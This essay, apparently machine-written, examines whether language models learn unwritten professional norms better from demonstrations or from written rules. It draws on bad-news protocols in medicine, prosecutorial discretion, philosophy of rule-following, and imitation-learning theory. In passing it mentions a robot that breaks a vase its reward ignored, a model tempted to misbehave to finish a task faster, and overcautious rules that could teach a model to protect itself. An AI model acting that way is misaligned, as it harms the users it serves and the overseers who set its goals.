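# Teaching AI models unwritten professional norms by demonstration or by written rules

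## What tacit professional norms are and how a model can be taught them

A professional norm is a standard of proper conduct in an occupation such as medicine or law. Professions write some of their norms down in codes and guidelines. Other norms are tacit, meaning that practitioners follow them and notice when a colleague breaks them but cannot state them in full. Tacit norms have become a practical problem for developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people now ask chatbots for advice they would otherwise seek from a doctor or lawyer. A developer can teach a model a norm by showing it examples of good conduct or by giving it written guidance, but it is not obvious which works better when nobody has managed to write the norm out.

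Telling a patient of a grave diagnosis and deciding whether to charge someone with a minor offence show where the difficulty lies. Both are professional tasks with detailed, public, widely used guidelines.

### The diagnosis and the charge

The best-known guideline for doctors giving bad news is SPIKES, a six-step protocol that Walter Baile and colleagues published in *The Oncologist* in 2000. The letters stand for setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, emotion, and strategy and summary. *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* (McCollom and Tsang, 2026) describes how the doctor finds a private room, sits down and mutes the phones, then asks what the patient understands about the illness and how much they want to hear. The doctor warns that difficult news is coming and gives it in plain language, a little at a time, pausing to check that the patient has followed. When the patient reacts, the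 doctor acknowledges the emotion or offers a supportive silence, and the conversation ends with a plan.

A doctor could follow all of this specific advice and still do the job badly. Ten seconds of silence may support one patient and feel like abandonment to another, and a good doctor can usually tell which from the patient's face. Narayanan, Bista and Koshy (2010), in *‘BREAKS’ Protocol for Breaking Bad News*, offer a different protocol and concede at the outset that how much truth to disclose is subjective. Sometimes the steps do not fit the setting. In obstetric ultrasound, as *Breaking Bad News in Obstetrics and Gynecology* points out, the doctor makes the diagnosis and communicates it almost simultaneously, which leaves no time for the preparation that SPIKES puts first. Patients interviewed for *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for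 oncologists* valued a doctor who waits for their reaction, but some worried that a doctor who kept strictly to a protocol would seem more distant.

Many doctors learn to break bad news without a protocol. None of the doctors surveyed for *Breaking bad news* knew of one, and the largest group, 42%, had learned by watching other specialists.

The guideline for prosecutors in England and Wales is the Crown Prosecution Service's *Code for Crown Prosecutors*, which sets out a two-stage test. At the evidential stage, the prosecutor asks whether a court is more likely than not to convict. If so, the prosecutor then asks whether the public interest requires a prosecution, using seven questions: how serious the offence was, how culpable the suspect is, what harm the victim suffered, how old and mature the suspect was, how the offence affected the community, whether prosecution is proportionate, and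 whether any source of information needs protection.

In *The law in action*, a lecture to law students, Max Hill (2023), then head of the service, described an 11-year-old who steals a chocolate bar for the first time. He used the case to show that good evidence does not always make a prosecution right. A trainee could reach that conclusion from the Code alone, since the offence is trivial, the suspect is a young child and there is no earlier offending. Now suppose the thief is fifteen, this is the sixth theft from the same shop, and the elderly owner has become afraid to open in the afternoons. The thief's age still counts against a charge, but the repetition and the owner's vulnerability count in favour. Under the Code, the weight of each factor varies with the facts, and a single factor may outweigh several on the other side. Two prosecutors could therefore answer all seven questions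 identically and still disagree about whether to charge. The Code does not supply an experienced prosecutor's sense of how much each answer matters in a particular case.

Lawyers disagree about how much of that sense anyone can put into words. In *The Federal Prosecutor*, Robert Jackson (1940), then Attorney General of the United States, told a meeting of federal prosecutors that the qualities of a good one were as "impossible to define" as a gentleman's, and that anyone who needed to be told would not understand anyway. Hill, by contrast, wants room for compassion in charging decisions, but as a reasoned decision within a published framework and not as one prosecutor's "feeling", and his service has issued more than 300 pieces of guidance to supplement the Code. The two positions are partly compatible, because a prosecutor may be able to explain why this fifteen-year-old should not face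 a charge and still be unable to state a rule that would settle the next case. If that is common, examples with reasons could teach a model something that both bare examples and general rules leave out.

### Tacit knowledge, skills and norms

The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In his best-known example, a person can recognize a friend's face among thousands without being able to say which features they recognized it by. The sociologist Harry Collins later separated kinds of tacit knowledge that someone could in principle spell out from kinds that perhaps nobody could.

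Most stock examples of tacit knowledge, such as riding a bicycle or kneading dough, are skills, meaning abilities to perform well. A tacit norm is a standard of proper conduct that practitioners follow and recognise but cannot fully state. For a doctor, keeping a steady voice is a skill, while the norm concerns when to stop talking. A prosecutor who drafts charges well may still bring one that colleagues think should never have reached a court, and a clumsy advocate may have excellent judgement about which cases to drop.

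The distinction between tacit skills and tacit norms matters because a model may acquire either without the other. A model might describe a prognosis in fluent, sympathetic prose to a patient who had just asked not to hear it, and a reader could easily mistake the prose for tact. A model might also correctly pick out the rushed consultation from a pair of transcripts and then rush the patient in its own replies. Skills and norms also differ in how people check them. Anyone can see whether a cyclist stays upright, but the only test for most tacit norms is the judgement of people who know the practice, and they do not always agree.

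### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train the model in stages by adjusting these weights.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, after each prediction, adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. That text includes textbooks, court judgments and memoirs, and very probably SPIKES and the Code as well, so before later training begins, every model has already learned something about how both good and bad doctors and prosecutors behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suspect in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that where later training leaves a gap, a model falls back on the expectations it formed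 in pretraining.

Midtraining is the same exercise on a much smaller set of documents, which here describe the conduct the developer wants. (Kutasov and colleagues call it synthetic document fine-tuning, because another model writes the documents.) In a toy experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different documents about the same taste in cheese. One set explained the taste by a liking for affordable things, the other by an attachment to American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were consistent with either value, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

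Those conversations belong to the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs each situation with an example response and adjusts the model's weights to make that response more likely in that situation. This is the most direct way to use a demonstration, meaning a recorded example of what an expert did or said in a particular case. In published work, though, the "expert" is often another model. For example, Claude wrote the example responses in the fine-tuning experiments of Kutasov and colleagues.

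In preference learning, people compare two responses and choose the better one, so nobody has to write an example answer. The developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then uses reinforcement learning. The first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, consider it a weakness that the score is a single number with no explanation. For a tacit norm, the lack of explanation is also part of the appeal, because the expert only has to recognise the better answer.

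A rubric replaces the single unexplained score with a list of written criteria, each scored separately. In the notation of Shan and Shao, the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where *c<sub>k</sub>* is a criterion, *s* is the score that a judge (usually another model) gives the response on that criterion, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for the doctor's conversation has three criteria: the response warns the patient before naming the illness (weight 3), uses plain language (weight 3), and asks how much the patient wants to know (weight 2). A response that does the first two earns 6 points out of 8. A response that does all three earns the full 8 even if it talks straight over the patient's first sob, because nobody wrote a criterion about that.

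Real rubrics are longer. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Even with a longer rubric, the judge can make mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents judges that gave high scores on a criterion when the response lacked the information or action that the criterion required.

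A constitution is a developer's document setting out the values and conduct it wants from a model. Shan and Shao treat it as the same kind of document as a rubric, but more general. In their account, a constitution establishes what matters before the model receives any request, and a rubric can then apply it to a particular one. The term doesn't imply a particular training method. Developers can turn a constitution into midtraining documents, use it to score answers, or, as Kutasov and colleagues did, have a model rewrite its example responses to fit the relevant passage.

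A developer or a user can also guide a model without changing its weights, by putting the guidance in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The prompt might contain the whole of SPIKES, or five transcripts of consultations that went well. This takes little work and is easy to revise, but the guidance has to be included every time and has to fit within the prompt's length limit. Prompts can also help produce training data. Kutasov and colleagues placed extra instructions in the prompt while Claude wrote its responses, then removed the instructions and trained a model on the responses, so the written instructions reached the trained model only as examples of conduct.

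### The options

Four kinds of teaching material come out of this, and most of them can enter a model by more than one route.

| Material | The diagnosis | The minor offence | Usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct alone | Transcript of a consultation that an expert handled well | The case file and the decision not to charge | Supervised fine-tuning; examples in a prompt |
| Conduct with reasons | The transcript, with a note on why the doctor stopped talking when she did | The file and decision, with the prosecutor's explanation | Supervised fine-tuning; examples in a prompt |
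| Experts' verdicts on other people's work | An oncologist picks the better of two consultations | A senior prosecutor marks a junior's decisions as sound or unsound | Learning from preferences |
| Written rules | SPIKES | The Code | Midtraining; a rubric; a prompt |

"Written rule" here covers any general statement of how to act, from a one-line instruction to a long guideline or a constitution, even one that favours judgement over rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. They still prefer to cultivate judgement in most matters, because rules fail to anticipate every situation, and they compare Claude to an experienced senior professional whom others trust to work without a rigid checklist. They also suspect that a rule can teach the wrong lesson.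 A model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't help the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. The comparison with senior professionals leaves open whether a model can learn from a written constitution the judgement that professionals build over years of cases.

Conduct with reasons is a demonstration that also explains why the expert chose that course. The explanation might be a sentence in the margin or a full argument, and it may not be the expert's real reason. Medical educators already use this format. *From threat to challenge* describes a planned trial in which all the students receive the written SPIKES framework. Some then watch a ten-minute video of a doctor carrying out the steps, with a written hint at each step about what the doctor is doing and why. The comparison group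 spends the same ten minutes on the written protocol, so that the video group doesn't have the advantage of more teaching time. Experiments on models need a similar control for the amount of text.

Written guidance can also be available where examples are scarce. Prosecutors decide huge numbers of minor thefts, but Hill counted only 25 charging decisions on assisted suicide in his time as Director, one of which led to a prosecution under that law. Those decisions would provide very little material for teaching a model the norm, whereas the guidance gives a full list of factors for and against prosecution.

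### What "better" could mean

The simplest measure is agreement with experts on familiar cases, those that closely resemble the training material. It is also the measure a model can most easily do well on for the wrong reasons. A model could match every decision in a set of shoplifting files by learning that children do not get charged, and would then misjudge the case of the frightened shopkeeper.

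Agreement on new cases is more demanding. A model that learns the doctor's norm from the oncology clinic should also apply it in the ultrasound room, and one that learns the prosecutor's norm from shoplifting should apply it to an offensive message that a teenager posted and immediately deleted. Success on familiar cases is poor evidence that a model will do this. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on ethical dilemmas much like those in their test, it misbehaved less on the test but did no better on a separate set of behavioural checks.

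Professionals also sometimes face pressure to break a norm. A family may beg the doctor not to tell the patient. A minister may want a particular person prosecuted, which is close to the abuse Jackson feared most, a prosecutor choosing the person first and then looking for an offence. For a model, the pressure may come from a persistent user or from a task it could finish sooner by behaving badly. Written rules might do best here, because a firm rule leaves less to argue about, but that is still an untested guess.

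All three measures use expert agreement as the standard, so they share its faults. If two good prosecutors disagree about the fifteen-year-old, no model can agree with both. Experts can also agree and be wrong. McCollom and Tsang recall that around the turn of the millennium many clinicians felt pressure to withhold information from cancer patients, for fear of taking away their hope. A model trained on faithful recordings of those consultations could have learned to withhold information too, and would have scored well on these measures for doing so.

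## Whether every professional norm could be written as a rule

Jackson told his prosecutors that the qualities of a good prosecutor were impossible to define, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody had defined them yet. If he was right, no written guideline could capture those qualities, however long, and a developer could teach them only by example, if at all. The best-known arguments for this kind of view come from philosophy and sociology. They establish less than Jackson claimed, and some are objections to teaching by example as much as to teaching by rules.

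### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then carrying it out.

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person has first considered a suitable rule, and has considered it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do, and they can do it well or stupidly.
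3. To consider the rule intelligently, then, the person must first have considered another rule, about which rules to consider and how.
4. That rule needs a further one behind it, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

People plainly act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle compares it to a world in which nobody has money and everybody hopes to borrow some.

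A person can know a rule without being able to apply it well. Ryle imagines a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it there. A further maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he could misapply that one too. Similarly, a trainee doctor who can recite the six steps of SPIKES, a protocol for breaking bad news, may not know how to apply them when the patient starts to cry.

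Some philosophers, including Jason Stanley, reply that the first step is too strong, because knowledge of a rule might guide what a person does without a separate act of consulting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* responds that a rule that works this way no longer explains the intelligence that philosophers introduced it to explain. The dispute matters less for teaching than for philosophy, since on either account somebody has to apply a rule at some point without looking up another. Hertzberg's *Acting Automatically* (2023) gives the example of an instruction manual, which is useful only to a reader who already knows what a screwdriver is and how to use one.

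Ryle thought it always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons for what a skilled person does, and he pointed out that logicians extract formulas from good arguments and teach them to beginners. His regress argument therefore gives Jackson little support, since it only rules out competence that consists entirely of rules.

### What a rule requires

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a different difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to continue a series by adding two, does so correctly up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, convinced that he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke turned such cases into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Take someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and define an odd operation, which Kripke called "quus":

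$$x \oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their sums all fit plus, but they fit "quus" equally well, a rule that gives the same answers as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their past answers therefore can't settle whether the right answer for 68 and 57 is 125 or 5. An instruction such as "count the two heaps together" can't settle it either, because "count" is open to an equally odd reading, and each further explanation of the rule also needs interpreting.

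Kripke's argument applies to demonstrations too. It begins from the fact that any finite number of completed sums fits countless rules, and those sums are demonstrations. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives a version for neural networks. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may be relying on pointed and floppy ears, or on slitted and round pupils, and we can't tell which from its correct answers. A model trained on shoplifting files could likewise have learned any of several policies. Words can sometimes narrow the choice, as the documents did in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment.

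Wittgenstein's own response was that following a rule is a custom. People who have grown up in a practice mostly apply its rules in the same way, and they correct those who don't. On this view, as on Ryle's, whether a rule works depends on the training its reader has already had.

The historian Lorraine Daston, in *Rules* (2022), distinguishes thin rules from thick ones. A thin rule is short and leaves no room for discretion, like a step in a computer program, and it works well where conditions are uniform enough that exceptions are rare. A thick rule comes with examples, caveats and exceptions, and its writer expects readers to adapt it to each case. Daston also describes an older meaning of "rule", a model for people to imitate. The *Code for Crown Prosecutors* is fairly thick, while the SPIKES acronym on a pocket card is thin, though a teacher can thicken it by adding cases. Ryle's and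 Kripke's arguments are strongest against thin rules given to untrained readers. A thick rule already contains something close to a demonstration with reasons, so anyone comparing rules with examples needs to say which kind of rule they mean.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins's classification, from *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), turns on why the knowledge has stayed unstated.

Collins calls tacit knowledge *relational* when people could state it but haven't, perhaps because they guard it or don't realise that anyone needs telling. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its arrangement and mount the capacitor upside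 down just above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which lowered its inductance so that the laser could work. A builder could get this right without thinking about inductance, and the explanation became common knowledge in the field only later.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain. A cyclist can't balance by working through the physics, although a scientist could write the physics down and an engineer could build a machine that uses it.

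*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in it. Collins's example is riding a bicycle through traffic, which takes a feel for what drivers and cyclists expect of each other in that city. This is the only kind of tacit knowledge that he saw no way to make explicit.

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch argued that a machine that merely repeats specified behaviour can salute but cannot greet. A salute consists of the same movements every time. A greeting is what they called a "polimorphic" action, one that requires different movements in different company, and a person who repeated one greeting everywhere would sooner or later seem hostile, foreign or mad. Which variation is right depends on what a society currently understands by it, and the machine has no access to that understanding. Collins adds that following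 a human rule often includes knowing when to break it.

Clinical tact involves all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Some of it is relational: an experienced oncologist may have good reasons for the order in which she tells a patient things, and would explain them if a trainee asked. Reading a face and steadying one's voice are largely somatic, and matter little to a chatbot that exchanges only text. Knowing what ten seconds of silence means is collective. The meaning varies with the patient, the family and the country, which makes keeping silent a polimorphic action.

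Legal discretion involves almost no bodily skill. Much of it is relational, such as an office's usual view of a sixth theft from the same shop. An office could write that down, and Hill's service has written down a good deal of this kind. But the public interest also depends on how seriously people now take a given offence, which prosecutors absorb from the society around them. The two parts probably can't be separated neatly in any actual case file.

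### Three senses of "cannot be stated"

For a person, Ryle's regress stops at training and experience that no rule supplied. For a language model, it would have to stop at what the model learned in pretraining, which is a good deal. A developer who writes "use plain language" doesn't have to explain which words patients find hard, because the model was trained on a vast amount of both plain and technical prose. The chess maxims failed because the poor player had no skill to apply them with, and a modern model usually has some. That skill may still be the wrong sort, since it comes from accounts of bad doctors as well as good ones.

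When people say that a norm cannot be stated, they often mean that a particular expert can't state it. Being good at a task and being good at describing it are separate abilities, so someone else may manage the description. Sorting day-old chicks by sex was once a stock example of an inexplicable skill, but researchers managed to describe it. An expert's failure to state a norm is therefore a reason to find a better interviewer or analyst.

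Sometimes the norm cannot be stated *briefly*. How much a suspect's age matters depends on the offence, the victim and the history, and an accurate account of this might fill several volumes. No trainee would memorise them, though a model can take in far more text than a trainee can. But anyone who tried to write the volumes would probably describe case after case and explain each outcome, so a guideline of that length would become a collection of demonstrations with reasons.

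The remaining sense is that nobody could state the norm, however many words they used, and only this sense rules out written guidelines in principle. Budding similarly distinguishes between a structure inside a neural network that nobody has yet described and one that guides behaviour but can't be described even in principle. She adds that whether a structure can be described depends partly on vocabulary, because technical terms may capture one that everyday words can't. The same could be true of a norm.

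Collective tacit knowledge is the best candidate for this strongest sense, but the evidence for it is hard to interpret. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that written criteria fall further short as more people take part in a judgement (a correlation of 0.46). They noted that this fits Collins's idea but declined to call the shortfall tacit knowledge. A norm that takes too long to write out would produce much the same shortfall. A norm's dependence on a changing society doesn't favour demonstrations either. Recordings of consultations from 1999 have aged at least as badly as the guidelines from that year, and amending a guideline is easier than re-recording a clinic.

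### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have long worked with written instructions that everyone knows are incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the objectives that developers give to AI systems with contracts between people. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

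Some gaps in contracts exist because the parties failed to foresee a situation or because drafting costs money. Others concern things no court could verify or nobody can describe without ambiguity. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting a judge with better information to fill it later. The Code does not fix the weight of each public-interest factor, and this seems to be a deliberate gap that lets the prosecutor who has read the file decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI objectives have gaps for much the same reasons, and that developers should routinely expect them.

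The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract doesn't cover vases either walks around it, because law and custom imply a term against breaking the client's things. A worker who ignores that term may have to pay for the vase, lose future jobs or feel ashamed.

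Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing in all the implied terms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. In their example, a robot carrying boxes has a vase in its path. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. The two researchers propose that developers instead build systems that can consult the surrounding norms as a worker does.

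In 2018 that was a distant aim, because the typical system under discussion received a numerical reward and was not trained on text. A language model has been trained on many accounts of breakages, apologies and negligence claims, and can often state the missing term when a user asks. But a model that can state the term may not act on it. A human worker knows the norm and has reasons to respect it, whereas a model's training has to provide both.

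Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from economics about workers who have several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores draws effort away from teaching creative problem-solving, so a flat salary can produce better teaching. Similarly, heavily rewarding a model for warning the patient and using plain words could make it worse at whatever the rubric leaves out. A developer might do better to give an easily checked criterion less weight, or even drop it.

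### Whether language models have tacit knowledge

Collins based his case against earlier AI on programs whose rules came from interviews with experts, but language models have led him to change it. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that these models come closer to human socialisation than any previous generation of machines, because they absorb a society's language directly. He also holds that language carries much of a practice. After decades of conversation with gravitational-wave physicists, he twice passed as one of them in tests where he answered questions in writing, though he had never done the physics. A model may likewise learn a fair amount of a practice from text.

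Collins's remaining objection concerns where a model's language comes from. A child learns what counts as true and decent in a small, consistent group before meeting the wider world. A model starts with the internet, where cranks and experts appear side by side. Developers then correct it by training it on human judgements, which Collins describes as socialising it in retrospect.

Collins and Thorne add that expert judgement forms largely in speech, within closed groups that models have no access to. Collins once asked physicists why they would ignore a competently written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They mentioned its style, its unknown journal, its author's thin record and its citations to a small circle. The physicists could state these reasons, but they could not have stated a threshold, such as how much self-citation is too much. Much the same may be true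 of prosecutors.

Collins and Thorne altered the Monty Hall puzzle to show what models miss. In the original, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks a box, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the last box doubles the chance of winning the car. In their version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they tried advised switching. They kept the answers of ten out of 14 people, all of whom suggested that a survivor might prefer the goat.

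The result is striking, but it rests on one puzzle and on models from April 2025, which are now several generations old. Collins and Thorne also predicted that later models would get the puzzle right once people had written about it, so a later success on it wouldn't count against them, though success on a new one might. For medicine and law, their point about speech seems to me the stronger part of their argument, because colleagues discuss a badly handled consultation in the corridor and seldom write it up. A transcript of the consultation would give a model the doctor's words to the patient, but not the corridor conversation in which colleagues give their reasons.

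Philosophers disagree about whether models have tacit knowledge, and to some extent about what the phrase means. Budding takes her definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, for whom a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour that the rule describes. A system that had memorised each answer separately would not qualify, even though it would behave identically on familiar questions. Davies thought neural networks could not meet his conditions. Budding argues that language models can meet a slightly relaxed version of them, because they represent inputs with similar meanings in similar ways. Her main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to rewordings and related questions, which suggests that a shared mechanism produces the answers.

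In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject all talk of language models having knowledge, partly because it treats what is only a model as an agent. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more experiments alone may not settle them.

Budding's distinction is useful to developers even if they don't settle what counts as "knowledge". Her evidence concerns the location of the Eiffel Tower, a fact that anyone can state, so it doesn't show that a model has tact, but it does suggest a test. If a model has learned how much a victim's vulnerability matters, altering the mechanism responsible should shift its decisions across thefts, assaults and frauds together, whereas if it has memorised a set of shoplifting files, the same kind of alteration should change only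 a few decisions.

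## What learning theory says about recovering a norm from examples

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule inferred from some cases will work on others. It can be used to calculate how many examples it takes to tell the right norm from others that fit most of the same cases, and to identify failures that more examples won't fix. Most of the results come from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Most of the experiments involve cars, games and software, so applying the results to consultations and charging decisions relies partly on analogy.

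### What fine-tuning rewards

Given *n* cases, each with an expert's response, supervised fine-tuning looks for the weights *θ* that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a case, *y<sub>i,t</sub>* is word number *t* of the expert's response to it, and *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to that word after reading the case and the expert's earlier words. The logarithm makes confident errors expensive. If the model gave the expert's actual word a probability of 90%, it loses only 0.1, but if it gave the word 1%, it loses 4.6.

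This formula doesn't refer to norms, so the method can learn one that nobody has named. Suppose an oncologist tends to ask an open question whenever a patient mentions a relative who died of cancer, and neither she nor her colleagues have noticed. Each time a model raises the probability of her next word from 10% to 30% at such a moment, it adds log 3, or about 1.1, to its log-likelihood. Training therefore favours weights that detect these moments. It also favours weights that predict her usual greeting, because the formula gives mannerisms the same weight as norms.

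The sum also gives every word the same weight, however much depends on it. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) compare two self-driving models trained to imitate people. One gets the better average score because it predicts slightly better where drivers position themselves on wide roads, a constant task, even though it is much more likely to hit a rare hazard. The same could happen with charging decisions. A model evenly split between charging a child and not charging has a loss of about 0.7 on the decisive word, but an improvement of 0.01 on each of a thousand routine words makes up for that more than ten times over. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose dividing the aim into many separate requirements, each with its own test cases and pass mark, so that a surplus on one can't offset a failure on another. Somebody still has to choose the requirements, which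 for a tacit norm means knowing at least which cases show whether a model has learned it.

### Two norms that fit the same consultations

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose software that learns a professional's methods by observation, and concede that many accounts of those methods will fit any finite set of observations. This is Kripke's point about "quus" again, but we can work out how serious the problem is for a particular pair of norms.

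Take two norms for the bad-news conversation. Under the *patient-led* norm, the doctor tells patients as much as they want to know. Under the *full-disclosure* norm, the doctor tells them everything, gently. Suppose that 95% of patients want to hear everything. With those patients the two norms require the same conduct, so only the remaining 5% of cases separate them. If a developer collects *n* consultations at random, the chance that none of them separates the norms is

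$$0.95^{\,n}$$

which is about 36% for 20 consultations and 8% for 50. For 25 demonstrations, the number of assisted-suicide decisions that Hill counted, it would be 28%. The developer needs 90 consultations to bring the chance below 1%. If the norms agreed in 99% of cases, even 50 consultations would miss the difference 61% of the time.

A real model has far more than two candidate norms, but the number of demonstrations needed grows slowly as candidates are added. If there are *N* wrong norms and each departs from the right one in at least 5% of cases, the chance that any of them fits all *n* demonstrations is at most *N* × 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. Getting that below 5% takes about 190 demonstrations for a thousand wrong norms and about 330 for a million. Demonstrations are therefore good at eliminating large numbers of norms that are often wrong, but poor at eliminating a single norm that is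 wrong only occasionally, and the difficult cases in medicine and law are often rare.

An expert could shorten the process by choosing the separating cases deliberately, if she knew what they were. She could also say why she acted as she did. Bayes' rule shows how much either would help:

$$\frac{P(\text{patient-led}\mid D)}{P(\text{full disclosure}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{patient-led})}{P(\text{full disclosure})}\times\frac{P(D\mid \text{patient-led})}{P(D\mid \text{full disclosure})}$$

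The odds of one norm over another after seeing data *D* equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability of *D* under the first norm divided by its probability under the second. When both norms predict the same behavior in a consultation, that ratio is 1, so two hundred such consultations leave the odds unchanged.

Suppose a patient says she would rather not know how long she has, and the doctor doesn't tell her. If a patient-led doctor would do this 90% of the time and a full-disclosure doctor 10% of the time, the doctor's choice is 9 times as likely under the patient-led norm. Even odds therefore become 9 to 1 in favour of that norm.

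A sentence of explanation can make an ordinary consultation just as informative. The doctor tells a man his prognosis, as both norms require, and adds a note: "I gave him the figures because he asked for them." A full-disclosure doctor is more likely to write that the man had a right to know. If a patient-led doctor would write the note about his asking 40% of the time and a full-disclosure doctor only 4% of the time, the odds become 10 to 1 in favor of the patient-led norm. Reasons might therefore make any consultation useful for choosing between the norms, including the 19 in 20 that don't otherwise help.

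These percentages are invented, and the benefit depends on how informative the explanation is. If both kinds of doctor write that sentence because medical school taught them to, say 40% and 30% of the time, the odds move only to 4 to 3. The starting odds matter too. If pretraining left a model favouring full disclosure by 20 to 1, one separating case would reduce the odds to 20 to 9, and it would take a second to reverse them. The figures measure how much information a demonstration contains, but fine-tuning doesn't explicitly do this calculation, and a model may extract less.

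### Mistakes that compound

So far each consultation has counted as a single decision, but a conversation has many turns, and what the doctor says in one affects what the patient says in the next. A model that has studied only good consultations may not know what to do after making a mistake. For example, it might give a survival figure to a patient who had asked not to hear one, and make the patient angry. The oncologist's transcripts may contain no patients who are angry for that reason, because she never made that mistake.

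Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic result that if a learner errs with probability *ε* per step in the situations the expert meets, it may make as many as *T*<sup>2</sup>*ε* mistakes over *T* steps when it acts on its own. The number of steps is squared because one mistake can spoil every step after it. In a 20-turn consultation, a first mistake in turn 1 may spoil all 20 turns, one in turn 2 may spoil 19, and so on, and these numbers add up to 210. With a 1% chance of a first mistake at each turn, the average is about 2 bad turns per consultation, within the formula's limit of 4. If mistakes didn't spread, the average would be 0.2.

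Ross and colleagues get close to the lower figure with a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

The extra cost is then roughly *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can repair the damage within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows with *T* instead of *T*<sup>2</sup>. When she can't, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. Delivering bad news probably involves both kinds of mistake, since a doctor can recover from a clumsy phrase but can't take back a prognosis that the patient had asked not to hear.

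Language models that work through long tasks do show this kind of drift. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared numerical representations of the situations that models and experts reached, and found that the gap widened as a task went on. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to two small models that fix software bugs, using a larger model as the expert. Either the learner or the expert was picked at random to act at each turn, with the expert picked less often as training progressed, and the expert always recorded what it would have done. The trained models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in a standard test, 3.9 and 3.6 points more than the best alternative method. That alternative also trained the learner on its own attempts, so those margins don't measure the benefit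 of doing so. The expert was also a program that could answer at every turn, whereas a human expert such as an oncologist would have to read thousands of partly failed conversations and write the next line of each.

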